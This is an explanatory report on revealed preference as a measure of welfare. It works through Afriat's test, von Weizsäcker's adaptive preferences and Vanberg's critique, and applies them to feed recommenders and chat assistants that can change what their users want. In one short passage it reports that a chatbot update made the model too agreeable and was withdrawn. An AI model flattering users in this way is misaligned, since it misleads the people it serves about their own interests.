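# Revealed preference as a measure of user welfare when feed recommenders and chat assistants change what their users want

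## How choices came to stand for welfare in economics and in product design

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what people prefer from what they choose and, with a further assumption, inferring their welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them. The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938, and economists still use it to judge whether a tax, a price change or a new product leaves people better off. Companies that run social media feeds and chat assistants reason similarly when they treat clicks, viewing time or return visits as signs that a product serves its users.

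### From choices to a ranking

Early economists mostly assumed that people seek pleasure, and they thought of utility as an amount of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure this amount accurately, and argued that social scientists should settle for knowing which of two things a person ranks higher. Samuelson went further and proposed to "start anew" by defining preference through choice, with no reference to anything in the mind.

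*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) gives the modern form of the reasoning. If a shopper buys basket x when basket y would have cost no more (p·x ≥ p·y, where p is the list of prices), the shopper reveals a preference for x over y. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference requires that the same shopper never reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to longer loops, in which someone reveals a preference for x over y, y over z, and z over x. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a result that suits real data. If a finite list of prices and purchases contains no such loop (ties aside), then there is a utility function, a rule that gives every basket a number, on which each purchase scores at least as high as anything else the shopper could have bought for the same money. If the list does contain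 a loop, there is no such function. The numbers only rank the baskets, so a score of eight does not mean a basket is twice as good as one that scores four.

Suppose coffee costs £2 and tea £1, and a shopper buys four coffees and one tea for £9, when one coffee and four teas would have cost £6. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper buys one coffee and four teas for £9, when the first basket would now have cost £6. These purchases fail Afriat's test because each week the shopper turned down a cheaper basket that they chose in the other week. An economist who sees only the receipts cannot tell whether the shopper was careless or came to like tea between the two weeks. The test checks whether a single ranking could explain all the purchases, so a change of taste counts as inconsistency. The test can also miss a change of taste if prices never bring the old and new tastes into conflict.

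Inconsistency is also not always a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who stays for tea at a friend's house when the alternative is going home, but leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Adding cocaine reverses the choice between tea and going home, which violates the weak axiom, but the visitor has acted sensibly on what the offer revealed about the friend.

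Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a formal proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot recover both a person's preferences and how rational the person is from behaviour alone. The observer has to assume something about one of them. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or may be losing on purpose.

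### From a ranking to welfare

To draw conclusions about what is good for the shopper, economists add an assumption, which Bernheim and Taubinsky describe as the view that people always choose what is best for them. In 2016, the economist Douglas Bernheim split it into three premises: people are the best judges of their own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern their judgements, and they seek to benefit themselves when they choose. He gives the example of a policy that leads a woman named Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. Whether she is better off looks like a matter of opinion. The three premises allow an economist to ask instead whether Norma would choose the salad, which is a factual question.

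Inferring preference from choice should be kept separate from inferring welfare from preference, because most critics attack the second step. Some economists widen the gap between preference and welfare by treating preferences as nothing more than patterns in choice. On that view, saying that Norma got what she preferred means only that she got what she would have chosen, and whether it did her any good still has to be shown.

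Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that people often prefer things for the sake of others, and that false beliefs lead people to prefer what is worse for them. They conclude that welfare cannot simply be the satisfaction of preferences. But they argue that when people are looking after their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them, their preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for them. This claim is weaker than the textbook one but more useful here, because one can check its conditions for each product.

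Bernheim also keeps choice at the centre while giving up part of the original assumption. Suppose Norma picks a yellow box over a red one because she remembers bananas in it. It actually holds pears, which she likes less than the apples in the red box. She has chosen the wrong box even though her judgement about fruit is sound. Bernheim would have economists set aside choices that rest on such misunderstandings and defer to the rest. He abandons the premise of stable preferences, since he thinks people often form an overall judgement only when they face a choice or a question. If someone's well-informed choices put the value of an object at $3 in one setting and $5 in another, he would report that range without trying to narrow it.

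Most decisions to open a feed are like the choice between boxes. People want the relaxation, news or company they expect from it, and they can be wrong about what they will get. Bernheim's method can handle the mistake of someone who scrolls to unwind and reliably ends up tense. A person who knows exactly how the evening will feel and wants it anyway hasn't made that mistake, but the case is harder if earlier evenings on the feed produced the desire.

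### One evening under three accounts of welfare

The second step also depends on what welfare is. In 1984, Derek Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three groups, a scheme that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* criticises but treats as the standard one. Hedonists say that what is best for someone is whatever makes their life happiest. Desire theorists say it is whatever best fulfils the person's desires over a lifetime. Objective list theorists say that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them.

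Suppose Maya planned to spend the evening practising for a choir audition but instead watches three hours of short comedy videos, which she enjoys more than she would have enjoyed singing. A hedonist counts the evening as good, at least if it doesn't make her less happy later. A desire theorist who gives most weight to Maya's wishes for her life as a whole counts it as a loss, because the next morning she still cares more about the choir. An objective list theorist who counts achievement and friendship as goods also considers it a loss, because practising would have contributed more to both.

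Suppose the evenings repeat, and by spring Maya no longer cares about the choir and most wants to watch the videos. The hedonist and the list theorist would judge these evenings as they did before, but the desire theorist may now have to call them a success. In both seasons, the platform's records show that she opened the app and stayed for three hours.

Each account of welfare faces a well-known objection. Robert Nozick objected to hedonism by imagining a machine that would give someone delightful experiences for life, which he thought it would be a mistake to enter. Critics call list theories élitist because they imply that things can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. The simplest desire theory holds that fulfilling more desires always makes a life better. Parfit challenged it by imagining a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for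 itself every morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. Taking the drug would fulfil one more strong desire every day, but it is hard to see any reason to start.

Economists settled on preferences for practical reasons, not by winning this debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare between people, whereas economists can observe choices and put a money value on them. Designers of digital products relied on choices for much the same reason, and they had far more choices to observe.

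### How a feed learns from behaviour

A feed recommender selects and orders posts, videos or products for each user by predicting that user's behaviour. *Agentic AI* (2026) traces how the large platforms came to rely on behaviour. In the mid-2000s their recommenders mainly looked for items related to what a user had searched for or engaged with before. Platforms later converged on signals such as time spent on an item, completion of a video, shares and comments. These signals are plentiful, don't depend on a rating scale that people may interpret differently, and record what people do instead of what they say. Franklin and colleagues add that many companies dropped systems built on users' own ratings of content because those systems predicted behaviour less well. That is a reasonable ground for dropping them if the goal is to predict behaviour, but it has little bearing on which signal is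 the better measure of welfare.

The pipeline on a large platform works roughly as follows. The description of the middle steps comes from *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents...* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), which argues for building recommenders out of language models instead.

1. The platform logs what each user opens, watches, likes, shares, mutes and reports, and for how long.
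2. When a user opens the app, a quick and rough filter picks a set of candidates out of everything available.
3. A heavier model, fitted to the logs, predicts how this user would react to each candidate.
4. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. The sum usually includes predicted engagement, signals from user surveys, and scores from classifiers that look for breaches of policy.
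5. A last pass adjusts the order, for instance so that neighbouring items differ.
6. The user's reactions go into the logs, and the next round of predictions draws on them.

The predictions come from the user's behaviour, but someone at the company has to choose the weights, which can change what the user sees first. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and each second of viewing 0.02. A photo from a friend has a 20% chance of a like and an expected five seconds of viewing, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A video from a stranger has a 5% chance of a like but an expected forty seconds of viewing, so it scores 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85 and ranks first. If a second of viewing were worth only 0.002, the photo would rank first, with 0.21 to the video's 0.13.

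X, formerly Twitter, has published the code for its feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the company's engineers announced the release on 20 January 2026. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post analysing the code, the model makes about sixty predictions for every post, including whether the user will reply, follow the author, block or report, and how many seconds the user will spend looking. Some of these actions are signs of displeasure, so the system does not treat all activity as approval, but every prediction is still about what the user will do next.

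Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech Platforms*, argue that designs of this sort rely on both steps of revealed preference without anyone stating them. Designers treat time spent on YouTube as time the viewer wants to spend there, and treat what she wants as what is best for her. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) identifies a problem in the first step, because behaviour logged at high volume mostly reflects fast, emotional reactions and is less informative about what people would choose on reflection.

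### How a chat assistant learns from ratings and comparisons

A chat assistant is a conversational AI system for general use, including companionship and advice. Its developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further on examples of good answers. Next, they commonly ask raters, who may be contractors, users or other AI models, to pick the better of two answers to the same request. They use these picks to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. In the usual form, the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. If A scores one point higher, the rater has about a 73% chance of picking it. The developers then train the assistant to give answers with higher scores.

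Training an assistant on people's choices between answers also relies on revealed preference, since it infers a ranking from those choices while allowing for noise. One difference is that the person choosing is often not the person who will use the answer. Another is that much of an assistant's training now uses mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check without relying on anyone's preferences.

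Companies also use users' behaviour to decide which version to release. Developers can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from conversations. They can also give a new version to a random share of users and compare those users' ratings, usage and return rates with those of other users.

### Three families of measure

Companies and researchers have three broad ways of finding out whether a feed or an assistant is doing its users good.

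Engagement metrics measure users' recorded behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, messages sent, daily return or retention. They are easy to collect for every user, but they record only what people did with the product. Satisfaction ratings record users' judgements of the service, from a thumbs-up to a survey answer weeks later. Those judgements depend on the user's tastes and expectations at the time.

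Counterfactual welfare tests compare users' lives with a system to their lives without it, or with another version of it, usually by random assignment. In a deactivation trial, for example, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a service for a while. These tests come closest to measuring whether a system benefits its users, but researchers still have to choose an outcome, such as mood, sleep or the money people would demand to give up the service. That choice reopens the dispute between hedonists and their rivals over what welfare is.

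A company that randomly assigns users to two versions of a feed and keeps the one with more viewing has learned which version causes more viewing, but not which is better for users. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) notes a similar gap in recommender research, where "regret" usually means the loss a platform suffers by recommending the wrong thing, and only a few studies examine what a user lost by following the recommendation. The same paper describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated substantial but uneven gains to consumers from personalised rankings over a plain bestseller list. They measured the gains as consumer surplus, the value of a purchase to the buyer beyond its price, which economists ordinarily infer from choices. Such an experiment can establish what personalisation caused, but calling the result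 a benefit still requires the assumption that choices reflect welfare.

### What companies say they optimise

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". After withdrawing an update that had made the model too agreeable, OpenAI changed how it uses feedback and began improving how it measures long-term usefulness, not just whether users liked an answer in the moment.

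So OpenAI rejects one engagement metric and keeps another, which is whether users return. Return is probably the better metric, since a user who wasted an hour has some reason not to come back. But inferring usefulness from return is still the second step, and it works only if people come back because the product helped them. A count of daily users would also include anyone who came back out of a habit they would rather not have.

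Whereas OpenAI published a statement of aims, X has published code, which mostly predicts engagement. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix's recommender, compares engagement under the current system with engagement under other plausible algorithms and treats the difference as value to the firm. It adds in passing that increased retention "should reflect greater consumer welfare". The paper doesn't argue for this inference, though it may well be right for a film service.

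### Where changing tastes come in

The approaches above are easiest to defend when people's tastes are stable. Afriat's test checks whether a single ranking could explain all the data. The standard route from choice to welfare assumes stable preferences, and a user who rates a service highly in June is judging it by the tastes they have in June. Yet Franklin and colleagues describe preference and behaviour as influencing each other, in that people do what they like and also come to like what they do. A recommender or an assistant that guides behaviour may therefore change its users' tastes, an effect this report calls a preference shift. Economists encountered this problem long before feeds existed, and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker made the best-known attempt to measure welfare despite it.

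The question is for which products, if any, changing what people want makes these measures unreliable. A route planner gives little cause for worry, because a traveller who uses it daily still wants to reach the station on time and can tell whether it got her there. Daily use of a video feed, or of an assistant that someone talks to for company, is much harder to interpret, because users may no longer want what they wanted when they signed up.

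## The argument that changing tastes leave welfare without a fixed measure

Welfare economists judge an economy by how far it gives people what they prefer. If the economy also shapes what people prefer, the measure changes along with what it is supposed to measure. The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, who has written about changing tastes since 1971, compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table (*Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, 2013). He believes economists assumed fixed tastes for so long because they saw no other way to judge an economy by its members' own preferences.

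### The argument step by step

The argument runs as follows:

1. Economists tell whether a change is good for someone by whether that person would choose it.
2. What people consume changes the preferences they choose by.
3. A choice reveals only the preferences someone has at the time. It cannot show whether those preferences are better or worse than the ones they replaced.
4. So when a change alters someone's preferences, choices alone cannot show whether it was good for that person.

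Von Weizsäcker imagines a person choosing between two baskets of goods who prefers whichever one they are used to. Someone who grew up on mild food may dislike very hot curry, while a person who has eaten hot curry for years finds mild food dull. An economist who asks which basket is better will get a different answer depending on when they ask. If the economist deferred to current tastes, they would always advise keeping the current basket. Von Weizsäcker finds this hard to accept, because economists have traditionally wanted to recommend reforms.

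This is a bigger problem for desire theorists than for hedonists, who can still use happiness as a fixed measure and look for other evidence of it, such as reports of mood. Desire theorists have two sets of preferences to account for. They could count only present preferences, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people think that satisfying just any preference makes a life go better.

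### Denying that tastes change, or ranking the tastes themselves

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker rejected the premise that consumption changes preferences. As von Weizsäcker describes their 1977 article, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, they proposed that everyone has the same preferences and that these never change. In their view, attributing behaviour to a difference in tastes does not explain it. On this account, someone who comes to love opera after a year of listening still wants enjoyment, as before, but has become better at getting it from opera.

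If Stigler and Becker are right, there is a fixed measure, but it is hard to infer from behaviour. A new taste for opera and a new skill at enjoying it would produce the same ticket purchases. Their view also allows that people can end up worse off. Suppose Maya, who gave up her choir for short videos, has always wanted enjoyment and has lost the ability to get much of it from singing. Watching videos may now be her best option, yet she might have had better evenings if she had kept practising. Her choices in spring would show that the change was good for her only if she had foreseen these effects in autumn and accepted them. Stigler and Becker do assume that people are fully rational, but this is a strong assumption to make about someone opening an app.

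Von Weizsäcker answers that economists use the word "preferences" for two purposes. When they explain behaviour, they call whatever they have not yet explained a preference, and he agrees that the less of it the better. When they judge an economy, they use preferences to mark out the decisions that belong to the individual, whatever caused them. He compares this to voting, where a ballot counts no matter why the voter cast it. Fully explaining what caused someone's tastes would therefore not settle how much weight those tastes should have.

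*A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing* (Day, 1986), which began as a discussion of von Weizsäcker's work, describes an older philosophical tradition in which experience shapes behaviour, but a fixed, innate "deep structure" determines how it does so. Someone who knew that structure might be able to predict that Maya would lose interest in the choir. The prediction would not settle whether she is better off, because a fixed rule for how tastes change does not provide a fixed ranking of what is good for her.

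Amartya Sen, and Becker in later work, suggested that people also have preferences about their preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that she didn't. If people can rank their own possible tastes, they can say whether a change of taste was welcome, and it is false that a person's own outlook gives no basis for ranking one set of tastes above another. Von Weizsäcker objects that this approach only brings back fixed preferences at a higher level, because it assumes that preferences about preferences never change. If by spring Maya has also stopped wishing that she cared about the choir, the problem returns. A later section discusses which standard to use, and therefore whether her earlier wish should still count.

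### Von Weizsäcker's reply: compare by small improvements

Von Weizsäcker accepts that consumption changes tastes but wants to do without a fixed higher ranking. He reasons that a measuring rod that changes length can still be useful to someone who knows how it changes. He therefore looks for a rule of taste change under which people's choices still form a consistent ranking.

He starts with what he calls induced preferences, written ρ(x), which are the tastes a person settles into after consuming the same basket x for long enough. In the simpler of his two models, the "class room model", people's tastes in each period are those induced by the previous period's basket. In the more realistic model, tastes change continuously. They might, for instance, follow an average of everything the person has consumed, with recent consumption counting most.

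Preferences are adaptive, in his sense, if, for any two baskets x and y, a person who prefers y to x while used to x still prefers y to x once used to y. The same must hold with "likes at least as much" in place of "prefers". For example, someone with adaptive preferences who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving and settling in. People whose tastes never change meet this condition automatically, so the theory includes the traditional one as a special case.

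The definition allows for the case in which people prefer whichever of A and B they are used to. It excludes the reverse pattern, in which people prefer whichever they are not used to. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, calls this pattern "anti-adaptive". A person like this values change for its own sake and could switch between the two forever, feeling better off after every move.

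An improving sequence is a series of baskets in which the person prefers each basket to the one before, judging by the tastes that the earlier basket induced. Von Weizsäcker considers someone who can either keep their present basket indefinitely or follow an improving sequence that starts from it. His Improvement Axiom is the assumption that they would choose the sequence, even though they know their tastes will change on the way, provided they expect that such sequences never lead back to the start. He regards this as a weak assumption, and it is the only place where he compares a life lived with one set of tastes to a life lived with another.

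The curry example shows how this can resolve the disagreement. In it, a dish comes in four strengths, from 0 (mild) to 3 (very hot). Someone fully used to a strength scores it at twice its number, so the four scores are 0, 2, 4 and 6. An unfamiliar strength scores lower by the square of its distance from the strength the person is used to. Someone used to mild food therefore scores the hottest dish at 6 − 9 = −3, below the 0 they give mild food. Someone used to the hottest dish scores it at 6 and mild food at 0 − 9 = −9, so neither person would swap.

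But the person used to mild food would accept strength 1, which scores 2 − 1 = 1. Once they are used to strength 1, it scores 2, and strength 2 scores 4 − 1 = 3. Once they are used to strength 2, it scores 4, and strength 3 scores 6 − 1 = 5. So a chain of improvements leads from mild to very hot, but none leads back, because every step down scores less than staying put. Von Weizsäcker would say that the hot dish is, in a certain sense, better.

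This verdict depends on intermediate strengths being available. If the only choices were mild and very hot, there would be no improving sequence in either direction, and the method could not rank them.

### When improvements cannot go round in circles

The method would fail if a chain of improvements could end where it began, because the person would feel better off at each step but have gained nothing. This cannot happen with fixed tastes, and von Weizsäcker's first theorem is that, under certain conditions, it cannot happen with adaptive preferences either. The intuition in his 2005 paper is that people with adaptive preferences resist change, so they accept only steps good enough to overcome that resistance. After moving, they value what they left behind less, which makes it harder for a chain of improvements to bring them back to it.

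There is a short proof for a special case. Write U(y; x) for the utility of basket y to someone used to x. Assume that any basket is worth at least as much to someone who is used to it as it would be to that person with any other tastes. In symbols, U(x; x) ≥ U(x; q) for every possible set of tastes q. Now take an improving sequence x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on up to the last basket, x_T:

U(x₀; x₀) < U(x₁; x₀) ≤ U(x₁; x₁) < U(x₂; x₁) ≤ U(x₂; x₂) < … ≤ U(x_T; x_T)

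Each "<" holds because the person prefers the next basket at the moment of moving. Each "≤" holds by the assumption that getting used to a basket never lowers its value. The scores in the curry example follow this pattern, rising 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. If the last basket were the same as the first, U(x₀; x₀) would have to be less than itself, which is impossible.

This proof needs cardinal utility, meaning numbers that can be compared across different tastes. If the numbers represent levels of well-being, the proof assumes that people are happiest with a thing once they have got used to it, which is much of what was in dispute. In his 2005 paper von Weizsäcker denies that such comparisons have any economic meaning, and in the 2013 draft he offers the short proof only to support intuition. The proof also works without treating the numbers as well-being, provided that some set of numbers fits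 all the person's rankings and obeys the inequality. For some adaptive preferences, no such numbers exist.

Von Weizsäcker gives an example with just three baskets:

| Tastes formed by | Likes best | Likes second best | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Let A be evenings of reading, B evenings of television and C evenings of gaming. Someone used to reading prefers television. Once used to television, they still prefer it to reading, but they now prefer gaming to both. Once used to gaming, they still prefer it to television but would rather read. Each row is a consistent ranking, and each move passes the test for adaptive preferences, yet after three improvements this person is back to reading. The short proof does not apply, because the inequality would again require U(A; A) to be less than itself.

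So adaptive preferences are not enough to rule out circles. The definition compares two baskets at a time, whereas a circle can involve any number. For two goods in varying amounts, the general theorem adds three conditions:

- **Continuity:** a small change in the baskets, or in the person's tastes, does not overturn a strict preference.
- **Non-satiation:** someone who gets more of everything they were consuming prefers the new basket.
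- **Regularity:** an indifference curve joins all the baskets that someone likes equally. If two different sets of tastes each have such a curve through the same basket, the curves either coincide or meet only at that basket.

With more than two goods, regularity must hold for any two-dimensional slice through the space of baskets, and von Weizsäcker adds a condition about detours. Roughly, if an improving sequence leads from x to z by way of y, then another must lead from x to z by way of some mixture of the two. The reader, viewer and gamer in the table had no mixtures to choose from. The condition is somewhat appealing because people who dislike change should not need a roundabout route. But the proof relies heavily on it to replace a long detour with a more direct path and then use the result for two goods.

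Von Weizsäcker proved an early result of this kind in 1971, for only two goods. He recalls that nobody in economic theory followed it up because many theorists thought it could not be extended. His latest version is in the open-access book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), where he repeats in the chapter *Improvement Sequences* that adaptive preferences rule out circles only with additional assumptions. For the model in which tastes change continuously, he proves the result for "smoothly adaptive" preferences, a special case of adaptive ones. In the summary of *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), he makes the result sound simpler by writing that improving sequences are free of circles "if and only if" preferences are adaptive. The three-basket example shows why the conditions should not be left out.

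### Reading a fixed ranking from settled purchases

The second theorem runs in the other direction and matters more for measurement. It concerns long-run demand, which is what someone ends up buying if prices and income stay the same until their tastes settle. At prices p, the settled basket x is the one the person would buy with the tastes that x itself induces. In von Weizsäcker's notation, x = h(p; ρ(x)) = H(p).

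The argument assumes continuity and non-satiation, that no improving sequence is circular, and that each set of prices leads to a single settled basket, whatever tastes the person began with. Under these assumptions, there is a function V(x) that ranks all baskets and does not depend on what the person is used to. V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improving sequence leads from x to y. Von Weizsäcker calls V a "quasi-utility function" because economists can use it like an ordinary utility function, even though it has a different meaning.

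The proof relies on Houthakker's rule against loops in revealed preference. Von Weizsäcker shows that if someone settles on y when x was also affordable, an improving sequence must lead from x to y. A loop among settled purchases would therefore produce a circular improving sequence, which the theorem assumes cannot exist. Since there are no loops, settled purchases behave as if they came from a single fixed ranking, V. The same assumption also implies that preferences must be adaptive. If someone accustomed to x preferred y, and someone accustomed to y preferred x, then moving from x to y and back would be a circular improving sequence.

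This changes which purchases an economist should look at. The shopper who bought mostly coffee one week and mostly tea the next failed Afriat's test, possibly because their tastes had changed. Von Weizsäcker would compare only baskets bought after prices had stayed the same long enough for the shopper's habits to settle. If these baskets still formed a loop, at least one of his conditions would be false for this shopper.

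Adaptive preferences also change how an economist values a price cut. If coffee gets cheaper, a shopper buys somewhat more at once and still more after growing used to it, so demand responds more strongly in the long run than in the short run. Von Weizsäcker argues in a 2005 paper that consumer surplus remains meaningful under adaptive preferences, provided economists calculate it from long-run demand.

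There is some evidence that people come to favour what they have. If preferences adapt in this way, people who consumed more of a good in the past will want more of it now, at given prices. Von Weizsäcker cites studies of consumer demand, going back to Houthakker and Taylor in 1966, that found this pattern. The studies do not establish the further conditions that rule out circles, or show that everyone facing the same prices would settle on the same basket regardless of their past. Von Weizsäcker thinks that where the starting point does matter, people are very likely to end up with a basket that is better than anything close to it but not the best they could afford.

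A more basic limitation is von Weizsäcker's position, in his 2005 paper, that when people on a constant budget change what they consume because their tastes have changed, the change must count as an improvement. Maya has the same number of free hours every evening. As her tastes shift, she repeatedly moves a few minutes from singing to videos, and each time she by then prefers the new evening to the old one. Every step counts as an improvement, so if the other conditions hold, V ranks the evenings of videos above the evenings of singing.

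On this definition, nothing that people freely do within a fixed budget could count as a loss. That may be the right result for someone whose palate has developed. But the method depends on the assumption that people choose well at every step, which is the old assumption about choice and welfare applied to many small choices instead of one large one. Von Weizsäcker has shown how those choices can add up to a ranking even though tastes change between them, but not that the choices were good for the people who made them.

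### Whether a chain of accepted steps shows a benefit

The economist Christoph Vanberg pressed this point in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a comment on von Weizsäcker's 2014 article. He observes that the Improvement Axiom introduces an entirely new kind of preference. Elsewhere in the theory, people choose between baskets at a given moment, but in the axiom they choose between sequences of baskets, including periods in which they will have different tastes. Von Weizsäcker had acknowledged in 2005 that he needed "some kind of 'meta-preferences'" and wanted to keep them to a minimum. His reply therefore still relies on the idea of ranking one's own tastes, though much less than Sen or Becker do.

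Vanberg also doubts that the axiom is true in general. He finds it plausible for someone learning to play the piano, who may well welcome the tastes that practice will bring, but much less plausible for alcohol and tobacco. People come to value these more as they consume them, so preferences may well be adaptive there, but someone might refuse to start down that path if they could see where it led. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and only the axiom distinguishes them. Since the axiom is about whether people would agree to the whole path, one would have to ask them, or find a choice that reveals their answer, before using V to measure their welfare.

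Even where the axiom holds, it concerns sequences of baskets, while V ranks individual baskets. Deriving that ranking requires the further assumption that if someone prefers a sequence to staying where they are, the basket at the end is better for them than the one at the beginning. Vanberg says von Weizsäcker leaves this assumption unstated. It seems reasonable when the steps are short and the person spends most of their life at the end. It is doubtful when much of the sequence's appeal is in its early steps, as it might be for someone who enjoys the first few months of a game and then keeps playing out of habit.

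In the curry example, the person used to mild food would accept every small step toward the hottest dish but refuse to jump straight to it. Vanberg's most serious worry is that if V shows what is truly better, a government could use it to justify forcing people to jump, much as a parent makes a child play the piano. Von Weizsäcker wants a theory for a free society, in which a person's choice is legitimate simply because it is theirs. Vanberg replies that, on this view, there is no need for V or any other single correct ranking, and it makes no difference whether preferences are adaptive.

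Von Weizsäcker's account of innovation has a related difficulty, which is that people's later approval of a change is weak evidence in a theory where they come to favour what they have. He describes "preference entrepreneurs", who launch products that most people would have voted against but later agree were an improvement. He regards this as a strength of market economies, because majorities with adaptive preferences would otherwise vote for stagnation. But in the stand-off between A and B, people would be glad afterwards whichever way they had moved. Better evidence would be that people were willing to take each step before they took it.

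The two also disagree about how well established adaptive preferences are. Von Weizsäcker calls the success of western society over several centuries "proof" of them (the quotation marks are his). He argues that if preferences were anti-adaptive, people would be too unpredictable for stable institutions. Vanberg answers that much of human behaviour is unpredictable and that institutions constantly change. Ruling out anti-adaptive preferences would also leave many possibilities besides adaptive ones. Vanberg does accept that people tend to value what they have chosen before, and cites experimental evidence for this.

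Vanberg thinks a fuller theory would separate a person's preferences from the rewards, internal or external, that their behaviour brings. Habits often form because a behaviour was rewarding, but von Weizsäcker's model includes only the resulting preferences, not the rewards. This matters for welfare because a preference might persist after the reward has faded, and the habit would still rank highly under V.

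### Adaptation to deprivation

Philosophers and development economists often use the term "adaptive preferences" for something else, here called adaptation to deprivation. The political theorist Jon Elster took his example from the fable of the fox that stops wanting grapes, and decides they are sour, because it cannot reach them. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, since the fox does not choose its new attitude and may not notice the change.

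Sen used the idea to criticise measures of welfare based on satisfaction. People who have lived with poverty or subordination for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems realistic. An economist who judged their lives by how many of their desires they had fulfilled could conclude that they were doing well. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable supply of clean water and had not protested until a government programme encouraged them to believe that their situation could change. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that one should also look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can get enough food, an education or work outside the home.

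Von Weizsäcker sees a close relation between Elster's idea and his own. The fox fits his framework because, as with A and B, its preference depends on what it is used to: it prefers going without grapes while it has none, and would perhaps prefer grapes if it were used to them. But his definition does not depend on why people have what they have, so they can adapt to a promotion as easily as to a loss. He thinks such adaptation makes welfare economics possible, whereas Elster, Sen and Nussbaum treat adaptation as a reason to distrust what people say they want.

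Von Weizsäcker and Nussbaum could still agree about some cases. Suppose a woman who has never been allowed to work outside the home says that she has no wish to. She might gladly attend a weekly class, then earn a little from sewing, then take a job, and never want to go back. If so, V ranks the job above staying at home, and von Weizsäcker can reach Nussbaum's conclusion from the woman's own preferences. But someone has to offer her the class. If her family forbids even that first step, her choices will never reveal the improving sequence, and an economist who sees only those choices will find nothing wrong.

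Someone who joins a social network or starts talking to a chat assistant has usually gained an option, so von Weizsäcker's sense of adaptation fits them better than the fox's. But the two can overlap. A lonely person may turn to an assistant because friends are hard to find, grow used to its company, and stop looking for friends.

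## How the same choices can hide a gain or a loss

The company behind a chat assistant can see that someone has talked to it every evening for a year, but not whether it made that person's year better. One user may keep coming back because the assistant taught them something they now enjoy, and another because evenings without it have become hard to bear. If both use it equally often and would ask for the same payment to stop, the company can't tell from this data which user it helped and which it harmed.

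### Uninformative, noisy and misleading data

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a user is better or worse off than before they took up a service. By Bayes' rule, once the analyst has seen some data, the odds that the user has gained are

prior odds × P(data | gain) / P(data | loss)

The fraction compares the probability of the data if the user gained with the probability of the same data if the user lost. When the two are equal, the fraction is 1 and the data are uninformative, so the analyst should keep the odds they started with.

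A larger sample can make up for noise, but only if the data carry some information about whether users have gained or lost. Suppose users who have gained open the app on 60% of days and users who have lost open it on 50%. Seeing a user open the app on one day then multiplies the odds that they have gained by 1.2, and seeing it ten days in a row multiplies the odds by about six, assuming that one day's use does not affect the next. But if both kinds of user open the app on 60% of days, even ten thousand days of records will not change the odds.

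Data can also mislead an analyst who misinterprets frequent use. Suppose the users who are worse off open the app on 60% of days, but the analyst takes frequent use as a good sign. More data will then make the analyst more confident in a false conclusion. The data are still informative, because an analyst who learned how often each group actually opens the app could treat frequent use as a warning. If the data were uninformative, learning the true rates would not help, and the analyst would need a different kind of data.

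### Two users with the same record

Asha and Ben each start talking to the same assistant for an hour every evening. Asha practises her Spanish, and Ben talks about his day. Before they start, both have a welfare of 10 on a scale of how well their lives are going at the time. In the first month, the assistant raises each person's welfare to 11.

After that month, both are used to the assistant. Asha's Spanish is now good enough for long conversations, which she enjoys a great deal (14), and an evening without the assistant is as good as it was before she started (10). Ben has come to expect a listener who is never tired or busy. He enjoys the assistant less than he did (8), but his friends now seem inattentive by comparison, and an evening without it is even worse (4).

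| | Asha, with | Asha, without | Ben, with | Ben, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Once used to it | 14 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Each of them gains 1 point by starting and 4 points by continuing, so both start and continue. They also have the same willingness to accept, which is the smallest payment for which they would give up the assistant for a stated time. If each values a point of welfare at £5 a week, each would ask £5 to go without it for a week at the beginning and £20 later. If the company raised its price, both would cancel at the same price. Yet Asha's welfare has risen from 10 to 14, while Ben's has fallen from 10 to 8.

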